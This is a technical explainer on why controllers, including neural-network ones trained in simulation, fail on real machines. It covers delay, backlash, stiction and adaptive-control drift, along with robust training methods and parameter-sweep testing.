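τ = arccos(a/2) / √(4 − a²)

With a gain of 2, the tolerable delay is 0.60 seconds for a = 1 and 0.58 seconds for a = 1.2. With a gain of 10, the tolerable delay for a = 1 falls to 0.15 seconds. In a simulator without delay, the higher gain would score better because it responds faster, and its lower tolerance for delay would not show up.

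Too much delay causes a growing oscillation whose period depends on the delay. At the edge of instability with a = 1, the period is six times the delay for a gain of 2 and a little over four times the delay for a gain of 10. An engineer who sees an oscillation with a period in that range has reason to look for delay in the loop.

Delay also shrinks the region of attraction. Suppose that a = 1, the delay is 0.2 seconds, and no earlier command is in transit when the run starts at x = 0.9. Before the first correction arrives, x grows to 0.9·e^0.2 = 1.10. This is past the boundary at 1, so the controller can no longer bring the plant back, even though the loop would be stable with three times as much delay according to the linear calculation.

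### Slow actuators

A motor needs time to reach the torque that the controller asks for. DFKI's *Controller Robustness*, a documentation page from the German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes a simple way to include this in a simulator. At each step the simulator applies

τ_new = τ_old + k · (τ_desired − τ_old)

where τ is now torque. With k = 1 the motor responds perfectly. With k = 0.2 it has made 49% of a requested change after three steps and 89% after ten. With k above 1 it overshoots the request. A lag of this kind uses up phase margin just as delay does, and equally at every amplitude.

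Many actuators also have a maximum speed, or rate limit, which matters only for large or fast movements. Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, say that the flight control system of an unstable aircraft like the Gripen typically provides a phase margin of 45°. When a rate limit takes effect, the extra phase shift drastically reduces the stability margins and raises the risk of pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and reinforce the motion they are meant to stop.

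A rate limit can quickly use up that margin, and gentle manoeuvres would never reveal the problem. If a sine-wave command demands much more than the actuator's maximum speed, the actuator travels at full speed in one direction and then the other, tracing a triangle wave that lags the command. At a demand of 2.2 times the maximum speed, the lag is already 45° and the movement is about 40% smaller than the command. The smaller movement is also dangerous on an unstable plant, because the loop needs a minimum gain to keep it stable.

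### Flexible modes

Shafts, arms and wings bend, and each has frequencies at which it rings. Take a plant whose output is simply the integral of the command, with the controller u = −K·y. This loop is stable for every positive K. If a flexible shaft between motor and load adds a resonance at frequency ω_f with damping ratio ζ, the loop is stable only for

K < 2 · ζ · ω_f

A lightly damped resonance at 10 radians per second with ζ = 0.01 limits the gain K to 0.2. Above that limit, the shaft rings at its own frequency. At the limit, the loop takes about 5 seconds to remove most of an error, though the resonance has a period of only 0.6 seconds. Damping is hard to predict and can change with load and wear, so a gain that was safe on one unit may be too high on another.

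Stein's "available bandwidth" is the frequency up to which the real loop stays close to its nominal design. Unmodelled effects, actuator limits and digital electronics help to set it, and no choice of controller can raise it. This limit matters most for unstable plants. If a plant diverges by itself at rate p and the available bandwidth is Ω, the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) must reach at least about e^(πp/Ω) at some frequency below Ω.

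Stein gives the example of a person balancing a stick on one hand, with reactions that limit the available bandwidth Ω to about 2 Hz. The peak of the sensitivity S must be at least about 2 for a 1 m stick and about 12 for a 10 cm stick. With a peak of 12, the loop transfer function L passes within a twelfth of −1, so a change in L of roughly 8% in the wrong direction destabilises the loop. A learned controller faces the same limit however long it trains. If its simulator leaves out everything that limits Ω, the short stick will look easy to balance.

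### Stiction

Static friction, which made the throttle-valve results vary from run to run, holds two surfaces together until the force between them exceeds a breakaway value. A purely proportional controller stops short of the target when its force can no longer overcome friction. An integral term removes this error, but jerkily. *Stick-slip and convergence of feedback-controlled systems with Coulomb friction* (2020) describes a cycle in which the machine sticks, the constant remaining error makes the integral force grow steadily, and the machine eventually breaks away and slips.

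Integral action can take a long time to free a stuck machine. Suppose breakaway takes 2 newtons, the proportional gain is 1 newton per millimetre, and the integral gain is 1 newton per millimetre per second. A machine stuck 0.1 mm from its target, with the integral at zero, moves again after 19 seconds. At 0.01 mm it takes more than three minutes. A ten-second test would end before the machine moved in either case, and would record only a machine at rest with a tiny error.

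Long-run behavior depends on the kind of friction. *Global asymptotic stability of a PID control system with Coulomb friction* (2016) considers friction that is equally strong at rest and in motion, and proves that the position converges to the target even though the machine sticks and slips on the way. On many real contacts, friction drops once sliding starts. The force that built up to break the contact is then too large and can carry the machine past the target, where it sticks again and the integral starts to build up the other way. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, producing a slow oscillation called hunting. Hunting is a type of limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size.

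A mechanical change can reduce the oscillation without removing it. *Friction-induced instability and vibration in a precision motion stage* (2019) simulates a PID-controlled positioning table with a friction isolator, which is a flexible joint between the table and its bearing. Adding the isolator without changing the gains made the limit cycle much smaller, but at some other gains the table with the isolator moved chaotically.

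A neural network that acts only on the present measurements has no integral term, so it can't hunt in this way. It stops short of the target, like the proportional controller. An inverted pendulum can't come to rest like this, because it keeps tipping until the command is large enough to free the cart. The cart then jumps, which results in constant rocking.

### Backlash

Backlash is the play between parts such as gear teeth. When the motor reverses, it has to cross the gap before the load moves. A gearbox needs some play to work when hot, and the play grows with wear. *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018) lists lost motion, limit cycles and a lower apparent natural frequency among the effects of backlash.

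KTH's *EL2620 Nonlinear Control, Lecture 8* (2010) analyzes a motor with a proportional controller and a gearbox that has play of 0.2 in each direction. Without play, the loop is stable at any positive gain, so its gain margin is infinite. With play, the simulated loop settles at gains of 0.25 and 1 but oscillates at a gain of 4. The gain margin does not help predict this oscillation. The phase margin is more informative, falling from 52° at a gain of 1 to 28° at a gain of 4, assuming a motor lag of 1 second, which fits the lecture's figures.

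One can predict the oscillation by treating the gap as a factor N(A) that shrinks and delays a sine wave of amplitude A, and looking for an amplitude and a frequency ω at which

N(A) · L(jω) = −1

This is the describing-function method, which is approximate because the gap also distorts the wave. At an amplitude of 0.33, the gap roughly halves the wave and delays it by about 40°, and the condition for a sustained oscillation holds at 1.24 radians per second. The simulation gave the same amplitude and a frequency of 1.26 radians per second. The gap weakens larger waves proportionally less than smaller ones, so the oscillation stays at this size. Halving the gap halves the oscillation but never removes it. A phase-lead filter, which makes the controller react earlier to changes, removed it in the lecture's simulation.

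A position sensor that reads in coarse steps has a similar effect. In another KTH example, a loop that is stable up to a gain of 2 with a perfect sensor should begin to oscillate at a gain of about 1.57 with a stepped one. Finer steps make the oscillation smaller but don't change the gain at which it begins.

Backlash also limits what standard robust design methods can guarantee. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) point out in *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* that it violates the assumptions behind these methods.

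### Controllers that keep adapting in use

All the controllers so far have fixed constants once training ends. An adaptive controller goes on changing its gains while the machine runs, which seems a natural answer to an uncertain plant. In the common scheme called model reference adaptive control, the designer specifies how the machine ought to respond, and the computer adjusts each gain θ by

dθ/dt = −γ · e · φ

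Here e is the difference between the actual and the desired output, φ is the signal that θ multiplies, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proved that such loops are stable when the plant's constants are the main uncertainty. The proofs required the plant to have the assumed structure.

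In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated the effect of a small departure from that structure. The controller assumed a plant with a single lag of 1 second and a gain of 2, but the simulated plant had two further, well-damped lags of about 0.07 seconds each. The controller computed u = k_r·r + k_y·y from the target r and the output y. On the assumed plant, k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would give exactly the desired response. With the gains fixed at these values, the full plant would also be stable, and it would remain stable for fixed gains until k_y fell to about −17.

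With adaptation on, a target that varied at 16.1 radians per second made the loop unstable within a 20-second simulation. At this frequency the output lags the target by 180°, so adjustments that should have reduced the error increased it. A slightly larger variation at 8 radians per second caused no instability.

The slow failures are more worrying for anyone testing such a controller. With a constant target and a small oscillating disturbance on the output, the output appeared to settle, but k_y drifted for several minutes until the loop became unstable. The disturbance appears in both e and φ, and their product has a non-zero average, which the adaptation rule accumulates. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. With a tenth of the disturbance, the drift takes a hundred times as long, and a test of ordinary length would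 show no problem. The loop also became unstable after a smaller drift in k_y when the neglected dynamics were poorly damped, as in a flexible structure.

An earlier version of the work, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version accepts their use with a safeguard, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

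In a reply printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström blamed the data the controller was learning from and advised, "don't fit a model to bad data". A constant target carries only enough information to determine one gain, and the controller was adjusting two. On this plant, every pair with k_r = 0.5 − k_y gives zero steady error, including k_y = −1 and the unstable k_y = −18, so a disturbance can push the gains along that line. Åström's remedy is a target that varies slowly enough and strongly enough to determine both gains. Where the designer cannot choose the target, the controller can monitor how informative its signals are, and add small test movements or stop adapting when they carry too little information.

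Rohrs and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. The target that destabilised their loop was already informative enough by the usual measure, so the variation has to be at low frequencies. They warned that even then the loop may tolerate only a very small modelling error. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) added that small neglected time constants can destroy a mathematical property on which the older stability theory relied.

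The other family of replies changes the adaptation rule. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, keep the adapted gain within a fixed range, a technique called projection. They prove that, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes those in Rohrs's example, all signals then stay bounded for any bounded target. A limit on k_y well short of −17 would have stopped the drift before it became dangerous. But bounded signals do not guarantee accurate tracking, and the designer must know enough about the neglected dynamics to choose a safe range. The theorem also does not cover the output disturbances that caused the slow drift, although the gain stays within its limit whatever the signals are.

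In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) considers engineers' distrust of adaptive control justified by its history of unexpected instabilities, but argues that explanations and remedies can restore confidence. The same concern applies when the model being adapted is a neural network. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives stability conditions that allow for a limited amount of unmodelled behaviour. A larger network may fit the plant better, leaving less behaviour unmodelled, but it can also reduce how much the loop tolerates. How these effects balance for a given network is still an open question.

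## Training for a range of plants

A designer who knows that the plant will differ from the model can allow for this in training. Training can minimise the average cost over many simulated plants, or the cost on the worst of them, instead of the cost on one model. The designer can also use a conventional controller and train only a limited correction to it. Other approaches let the controller identify its plant while it runs, or train it on the real machine.

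### Average cost and worst-case cost

With J(π, φ) again standing for the cost of controller π on a plant with constants φ, the three basic objectives are:

- Nominal: minimise J(π, φ₀)
- Average: minimise E[J(π, φ)], with φ drawn from a distribution p
- Worst case: minimise the largest J(π, φ) over all φ in a set Φ

A plant with one state is enough to make them disagree. Fujinami and colleagues use one in which the next state is a·x + u + w, where w is random noise of variance 1, and each step costs x² + 1,000·u². Suppose the model has a = 1.01, but the real plants have a = 0.97, 1.01 or 1.05 equally often. With the controller u = −k·x, the loop is stable if a − k lies between −1 and 1, and its long-run cost per step is

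(1 + 1,000·k²) / (1 − (a − k)²)

Each objective then picks a different gain k.

| Objective and its best gain | a = 0.97 | a = 1.01 | a = 1.05 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, k = 0.042 | 20.1 | 43.9 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Average, k = 0.085 | 37.9 | 57.0 | 119.6 | 71.5 | 119.6 |
| Worst case, k = 0.106 | 48.3 | 67.0 | 112.4 | 75.9 | 112.4 |

The nominal controller performs best on the nominal plant but is unstable at a = 1.05. The worst-case gain is the best gain for a = 1.05, and it would stay the same even if only one machine in a thousand had that value. Optimizing for the worst case makes sense if a single failure is unacceptable, or if nobody knows how common each plant is. The average is the better objective if the designer knows the distribution and can accept somewhat worse performance on rare plants.

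The infinite costs in the table are for endless runs. In 50-step episodes that start at x = 0, the nominal controller has an average cost of 46 over the three plants, and the controller with k = 0.085 has an average cost of 56. An algorithm that minimised the average cost over these short episodes would therefore select the nominal controller, even though it is unstable on one of the three plants.

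### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation minimises the average cost by sampling. The simulator draws new constants for each episode and holds them fixed throughout, and the algorithm improves one controller over all the episodes. Randomising the factor on the command, which helped on Doyle's plant, varies only one constant. Designers more often vary masses, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise together.

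Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the effect on racing quadcopters. They trained neural networks to fly through seven gates, multiplying each constant of the simulated drone by a random factor within 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of 1. Then they flew each network three times for 12 seconds. These are the results for the larger of their two drones, with rewards averaged over the three flights:

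| Variation in training | Reward in simulation | Crashes in simulation | Reward in real flight | Gates passed in real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4 | 2.0% | 13.0 | 8, 13, 8 |
| 10% | 92.8 | 1.5% | 72.2 | 46, 47, 46 |
| 20% | 88.3 | 0.3% | 71.3 | 48, 49, 48 |
| 30% | 74.0 | 0.1% | 62.9 | 42, 42, 41 |

The network trained without randomisation performed best in simulation and worst in real flight, and the smaller drone showed the same reversal. Randomisation of 30% also clearly reduced speed. It is unclear whether 10% or 20% works better, because the order reverses when performance is measured by gates instead of reward, and retraining either network might change the result.

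*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a similar failure. A controller trained without randomisation or noise survived 95% of its simulated runs, compared with 91% and 94% for two controllers trained with them. On the real bicycle, controllers trained without randomisation or noise vibrated strongly and fell at once. The 95% was measured in a simulator that also had randomisation switched off, so it reflects performance only on the nominal model.

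How widely the plant's constants are randomised matters as much as whether they are randomised at all. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.345 m/s with a narrow range, 0.201 m/s with a middle one and 0.265 m/s with a wide one. A controller that has to work on very different plants tends to be cautious on all of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the important constants first and randomising only what remains uncertain. It also warns against combinations of constants that no real machine could have. *Physical AI* adds that a range that contains the true value can still be of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value.

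### Theory for the linear case

Fujinami and colleagues prove how well randomisation can work for the linear quadratic regulator when the designer estimates the plant from N recorded experiments. They draw the training plants uniformly from a confidence region around the estimate, which shrinks as N grows. For large N, the average excess cost over the optimum is then, up to a constant factor, at most

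tr(H · F⁻¹) / N

Here F and H have the same meaning as in the lower bound for LQG, but they are matrices because several constants are unknown, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. No method can achieve a better rate, and nominal design, which treats the estimate as exact, achieves the same rate. The bound for worst-case design can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown constants, though Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that this gap is unavoidable.

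In this theory, randomisation has no advantage over nominal design when data are plentiful. Its advantage appears when data are scarce. In simulations of a three-state plant, repeated with 500 random seeds, randomisation and worst-case design both needed fewer experiments than nominal design to find a stabilising controller. The proofs support this result only for worst-case design. For randomisation, the proof requires more experiments than for nominal design.

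The bound also grows with the variance of the sampling distribution. A designer who keeps the same wide range after collecting more data may therefore be left with a larger bound than necessary. The theory assumes that the true plant is one of the linear models under consideration, so it doesn't cover unmodelled effects.

Minimising the average cost is difficult because the algorithm has no usable slope when the cost is infinite. Fujinami and colleagues skip any sampled plant that the current controller fails to stabilise. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can reach the best controller for a finite sample of plants, and bounds the extra cost of using a sample instead of the whole distribution. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) gives a method that preserves stability from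 one update to the next. These results all apply to linear plants, and training a neural network for a nonlinear machine has no comparable guarantee.

### Worst-case and adversarial training

Robust reinforcement learning optimizes a controller's worst-case performance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example that uses neural networks. The controller acts in the nominal simulator, but the algorithm also computes where each action would lead on three altered plants, such as carts with poles of different lengths. It then values the action by the worst of the three outcomes. On nine simulated tasks, controllers trained this way did better on unseen plants than controllers trained the ordinary way.

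They also tested whether more training would have been enough. On two of the tasks, they trained the ordinary controller on the nominal model for three times as many episodes. Its performance on the altered plants did not improve and could fall, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal model.

The worst-case method also beat domain randomisation over the same three plants, but the tests may have favoured it. For the pendulum, the training lengths were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m and the test lengths were 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 m. A method that concentrates on the hardest training plant would probably concentrate on the 1.2 m pendulum, which is closest to the test lengths. Moving the longest training length closer to the test lengths improved the results, which suggests that the choice of training set matters a great deal.

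Taking the worst outcome separately at every step also adds pessimism. It protects against a pole whose length changes from step to step, but a real pole's length is fixed. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore include a softer version that averages the three outcomes. This version beat ordinary training on eight of the nine tasks but never beat the worst-case version.

Adversarial training replaces the fixed list of plants with a second network that pushes on the machine. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, train this adversary to maximise the controller's cost minus a penalty on the size w of its push:

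minimise over π, maximise over w: E[cost − η²·|w|]

An adversary's push depends on the state, unlike the random noise that made the controller for Doyle's plant more fragile, so it can imitate the effect of a wrong mass or length. In simulation, Han and colleagues trained a controller on a cart and pole with fixed constants, then varied the pole's length from 0.4 to 4 times its training value and the cart's mass from 0.4 to 2 times. For most combinations, their controller never dropped the pole. An LQR controller did well near the nominal plant and deteriorated quickly away from it, but it did better than the learned controller when the pole was short and the cart was light.

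### Learning in stages

Wide ranges make training less stable and more conservative. The plant changes in every episode, so the algorithm cannot easily distinguish the effect of a poor controller from that of a difficult plant. Automatic domain randomisation starts with narrow ranges and widens each one once the controller performs well enough. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes how this method helped train a robot hand that manipulated a real Rubik's Cube in 2019.

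The continual learning of Yonezawa and colleagues adds kinds of uncertainty one at a time. Their car powertrain starts as a linear model. Training then varies the masses, adds variation in damping, introduces backlash of fixed width, and finally varies that width too. At each stage the algorithm minimises the average cost over the plants introduced so far, plus a penalty for forgetting:

E[J(π, φ)] + (λ/2) · Σ Fⱼ · (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

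The θⱼ are the network's weights, θⱼ* are their values after the previous stage, and Fⱼ measures how strongly each weight affected the earlier commands. Changing a weight that mattered more before therefore incurs a larger penalty. Over 100 random simulated plants, the mean tracking error was 0.64 with staged training, against 0.74 when training randomised everything from the start. The designer must also choose the order of the stages, and this comparison does not show how much the order affects the error.

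### A learned correction to a conventional controller

In both of those powertrain trainings, the network supplied only part of the command. Residual control keeps a conventional controller, designed on the nominal model, and adds a learned correction of limited size:

u = u_c + u_r, with |u_r| ≤ ū

Training chooses the correction u_r to minimise, for example, the average cost over a range of plants. The machine works tolerably from the first episode, so the algorithm spends less time on hopeless attempts. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) found that rewards varied much less between five training seeds when the network produced only the correction than when it produced the whole command.

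The limit ū also makes it possible to calculate the most harm the network can do. In the one-state example with k = 0.106 and a = 1.05, the correction can move x by at most ū / (1 − 0.944), or about 18 times ū, whatever the network outputs. The same paper gives a bound of this kind for general linear controllers, assuming that the model's error is also bounded and that the conventional controller is stable. If the conventional part has the nominal gain of 0.042, the loop at a = 1.05 is unstable without the correction, and the correction can hold x only while x is below about 130 times ū.

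A small ū therefore gives a strong guarantee but limits how much the network can compensate for a wrong model. If the conventional controller is already optimal for the nominal plant, any correction can only worsen performance on that plant.

### Inferring the plant from recent behaviour

A single compromise for all plants has a price. In the one-state example, a controller that knew a could use the best gain for each plant and would cost 56.7 on average, compared with 71.5 for the best fixed gain. One way to get closer to this is to give the controller its recent measurements and commands:

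u_t = π(y_t, …, y_{t−h}, u_{t−1}, …, u_{t−h})

Training still minimises the average cost over many plants, but the controller can now respond differently to each. It can in principle infer a, because (x_next − u)/x equals a plus the noise divided by x. But if x is typically about 3, 100 steps determine a only to within about ±0.03, which is nearly as large as the 0.04 difference between neighbouring plants in the table. Good control makes this inference harder because it keeps x small.

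Ferede and colleagues tried several such inputs for their drones, including up to three earlier states or motor commands. None gave a clear improvement in 1,000 simulated flights. Giving the network the drone's true constants didn't clearly help either, so poor inference cannot fully explain the result. The researchers suggest that longer training or different settings might have helped.

Another approach goes on training after the controller meets its plant. It looks for starting weights that do well after K further updates:

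minimise E[J(π_φ^K, φ)]

where π_φ^K is the controller after K updates on plant φ. Cao, Shen and Quan (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, do this in simulation, with a measure of stability in place of J. For a pendulum of 3 kg, when training had covered 0.5 to 2 kg, their controller performed stably after five updates, while ordinary training had not caught up after 20. On a small drone, ten updates achieved what otherwise took about 50. They count the drone test as outside the training range too, but its mass of 1.5 times nominal lies at the edge of the stated ±50%. Updating a controller in use also brings back the risks of adaptive control, such as slow drift on uninformative data.

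### Learning from the real plant

Training on the machine itself minimises J(π, φ_real) directly, so it accounts for effects that no one has modelled. The drawbacks are wear, time and the danger of exploration. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) compared training on hardware with training in simulation, using a hydraulic cylinder that presses against a spring. A neural network adjusted the two gains of a PI controller 100 times a second. They first trained the network in a simulator fitted to data from the same test bench, then continued training one copy on the bench while a safety filter altered commands that seemed likely to cause instability.

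| Force error in newtons (root mean square) | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 1.5 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in simulation, then on hardware | 5.51 | 5.95 | 8.71 | 11.35 |
| Trained in simulation only | 5.32 | 6.76 | 10.18 | 12.97 |
| Fixed gains | 3.27 | 6.31 | 9.73 | 12.97 |

Hardware training reduced the error by 12 to 14% at the three higher frequencies and slightly increased it at the lowest. The copy trained on hardware also had more training in total, so the comparison does not isolate the value of real data. Maitan and colleagues report results for one controller of each kind and do not report how much the results varied between repeats.

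The fixed gains were the largest the network could choose, so it could have matched their 3.27 N at 0.5 Hz by holding its output at the limit. Neither training method led it to do this. At the other frequencies, the network trained only in simulation was no better than the fixed gains, or slightly worse. The safety filter did not prevent instability at proportional gains above 100, so the network's range had to be restricted.

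Real data can also improve the simulator instead of the controller. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes SimOpt, a method that adjusts the distribution p over simulator parameters until simulated motions resemble recorded ones, and BayRn, which adjusts p according to how well the resulting controllers perform on the real machine. Both need far fewer hardware runs than training entirely on hardware, but they can correct only what the simulator has a parameter for.

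### Why a test on the training range overstates robustness

A natural test after randomised training is to run the controller on more random plants from the same simulator. *GzDRL* (2026) does this for a drone balancing a pendulum, with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10% in training. Over 1,000 episodes with randomised constants, the controller trained this way scored 643 and one trained on fixed constants scored 440. This shows that randomised training improved average performance, as it was meant to, but gives no evidence about a drone that is 20% heavier, which is outside the training range.

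Performance can fall off steeply just outside the training range. In the one-state example, the gain of 0.085 gives a cost of 120 at a = 1.05, the edge of its training range. The cost rises to 825 at a = 1.08, and the system is unstable from 1.085. Yet every test between 0.97 and 1.05 would succeed. The quadcopters show the same problem on a larger scale. Ferede and colleagues' network trained for the small drone at 30% variation had no crashes in 1,000 simulated flights of that drone, but it crashed in 99.8% of flights with the larger drone.

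*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends testing the controller on constants and delays held out from training. This shows how far a plant can differ from the training plants before the controller fails. But the test plants still follow the simulator's equations, so the test cannot show how the controller copes with effects that the simulator lacks.

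## Testing in simulation across the plausible range

A parameter sweep runs one finished controller on many simulated plants and records its performance on each. The tester lists what could differ from the nominal model, sets a range for each item, fixes a pass criterion, and chooses which plants to simulate. After the runs, the tester reports the spread and the worst case as well as the mean. The ranges and the criterion must be set before the runs, because someone who has seen the results can adjust either until the controller passes.

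A controller trained over a wide range still needs the sweep. In the simulations of *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), controllers whose training range overlapped with the test plants did not consistently outperform controllers trained over a narrower range. On one task, controllers trained over a narrow range did well even though all the test plants lay outside that range.

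### What to vary, and how far

The list starts with the model's own constants and continues with effects that the model lacks. Many of these can be added to the simulator as a parameter that changes nothing at its nominal value. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy did this in *A Verification-driven Approach to Control Analysis and Tuning*, using a standard benchmark of two masses joined by a spring. Besides the uncertain masses and stiffness, they included an actuator lag of up to 0.1 seconds, a spring force that grows with the cube of the stretch, and a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 on the loop gain. Setting these to 0, 0 and 1 restores the original benchmark. Stiction, backlash and sensor delay can be added in the same way.

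Ranges should come from measurements where possible. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained pendulum controllers for a simulated "real" plant with hidden constants. A few measurement runs on that plant closed most of the performance gap, and training over a broad range that contained the true constants could not replace those measurements.

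Measured constants have errors too, so Crespo, Slagel and Kenny, in *A Scenario-based Approach to Robust Control Design*, surround each measured plant with a set of nearby plants. The set should be large enough to contain the true values but no larger than the measurement accuracy requires. In their example, a controller met every requirement on all 100 sampled plants, but for one of them, an arbitrarily small error in its constants would have caused a violation.

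Measurements on a few new units don't cover wear, temperature or payload, so the ranges for these have to come from part tolerances and the intended use. *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (Weiser, 2025) lists such ranges for a solar-powered aircraft with a 27 m wingspan. Six aerodynamic coefficients vary by 15% either way and the centre of gravity by 10 cm, while altitude and airspeed cover the planned flights. The gusts follow European certification rules, but Weiser halves their strength near the ground because the aircraft will fly only in closely monitored weather. The test results therefore depend on the operator keeping to that weather restriction.

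Some parameters also vary together. A heavier payload, for instance, usually raises both mass and inertia. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends building these dependencies into the ranges.

Anyone judging someone else's sweep should ask how each range was chosen. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, point out that realistic ranges can make the results inconveniently uncertain, which tempts modellers to narrow the ranges.

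### The pass criterion, and tests that are too easy or impossible

A pass criterion needs a measured quantity, a limit and a run length. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) requires controllers for pick-and-place robot arms to meet five limits. A controller must succeed in at least 92% of attempts, drop at most 3% of objects and never collide with anything. The other two limits cap the cycle time and the rate of missed grasps relative to a baseline.

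Automatic scoring also needs checking. About 4% of Weiser's first simulated flights failed, but in several of these the aircraft's protection software had intervened as intended, and the scoring program counted this as poor tracking. Correcting such a scoring rule is legitimate as long as the tester reports the change and rescores every run, including those that passed.

A range is too easy if a crude controller passes everywhere in it, because the sweep then cannot separate good controllers from bad ones. A quick way to check this is to run a simple hand-tuned controller over the same plants.

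At the other extreme, some plants are impossible for any controller to handle. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car that must avoid hitting the car in front when the weather limits its braking. If the gap is 30 m and the car closes it at 15 m/s, avoiding a collision requires a deceleration of at least 15²/(2 · 30) = 3.75 m/s². On ice that allows only 2 m/s², the car would crash under any controller, so the crash can't be used to judge the controller's quality.

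Simple physics can identify some plants that no controller could handle. For other difficult plants, the tester can tune a controller specifically for that plant. If that controller succeeds, the plant is feasible, but a failure doesn't prove that it is impossible. Impossible plants still belong in the report, because the real machine will fail under those conditions too and the operator has to avoid them.

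### Choosing the test plants

The simplest design is a one-at-a-time sweep, which moves one parameter to each end of its range while the others stay at their nominal values. It takes 2n + 1 runs for n parameters, including the nominal run, but it can miss failures that occur only when several parameters change together. Suppose a loop becomes unstable when the plant's gain exceeds 1.3 times its nominal value, and that this gain is the product of a motor's strength and an amplifier's gain, each with a tolerance of 20%. The controller passes all five runs of the sweep, because changing one parameter raises the plant's gain to at most 1.2 times nominal. It fails when both parameters are at their upper limits, where the plant's gain is 1.2 · 1.2 = 1.44 times nominal.

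Recording the distance to the limit would have given some warning, since each change alone uses 0.2 of the available 0.3. One-at-a-time sweeps also show how performance responds to a single parameter, but they cover very little of the range. Saltelli and colleagues picture the combinations of parameters as a cube, with the nominal plant at its centre. The plants in a one-at-a-time sweep all lie within the sphere that just touches the cube's faces. With ten parameters, that sphere fills 0.25% of the cube.

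Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo, draws values for all parameters at once. If the motor and the amplifier vary uniformly and independently, 4.4% of the plants fail. A sample of 20 plants would contain no failing plants about 41% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 1% of the time. A later section covers how many samples a given claim needs. A common refinement, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once, which avoids accidental gaps in the coverage of any single parameter.

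Random sampling rarely produces extreme combinations of parameters. If eight parameters are sampled independently and uniformly, the chance that every one falls in the top or bottom tenth of its range is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000.

One remedy is to sample more densely where the results are mixed. Kim first ran a scripted controller for one robot arm on 10,000 plants spread over eight parameters, then on another 10,000 from regions where it had succeeded 30 to 70% of the time. The second batch locates the boundary between success and failure more precisely. But the same controller succeeded on 33.3% of the first batch and 63.9% of the second, so the overall rate of 48.6% mostly reflects how Kim divided the runs between the two batches.

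A corner sweep runs every combination of the parameters' minimum and maximum values. It finds the failure at 1.44 immediately, but the number of runs doubles with each parameter, from 256 for eight parameters to about a million for twenty. It also misses failures that occur only between the extremes. For example, a machine may shake badly only when its resonance matches its motor's 10 Hz ripple, and a sweep that tests resonances of 8 and 12 Hz would miss this.

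In an active search, an optimisation algorithm varies the parameters to make the controller's performance as bad as possible. In *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, Forssell and Hydén compared this with a grid search for the largest angle between wing and airflow that a difficult manoeuvre could produce in a simulated fighter aircraft. The grid combined 30 pairs of speed and altitude with extreme values of five constants, and the largest angle in its 2,160 runs was 30.1°. Simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer steps in the wrong direction as it goes on, reached 33.2° in 392 runs. The five constants were at or near the same limits in both results, but the speed and altitude that gave 33.2° lay between the grid points.

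With sixteen parameters, the search reached 38.0° in 716 runs. A comparable grid would have needed about 490,000 runs, or nearly four months at 20 seconds each. Airbus, which relied mainly on grids and random sampling, also wanted faster ways to detect the worst case, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on an EU flight-control project.

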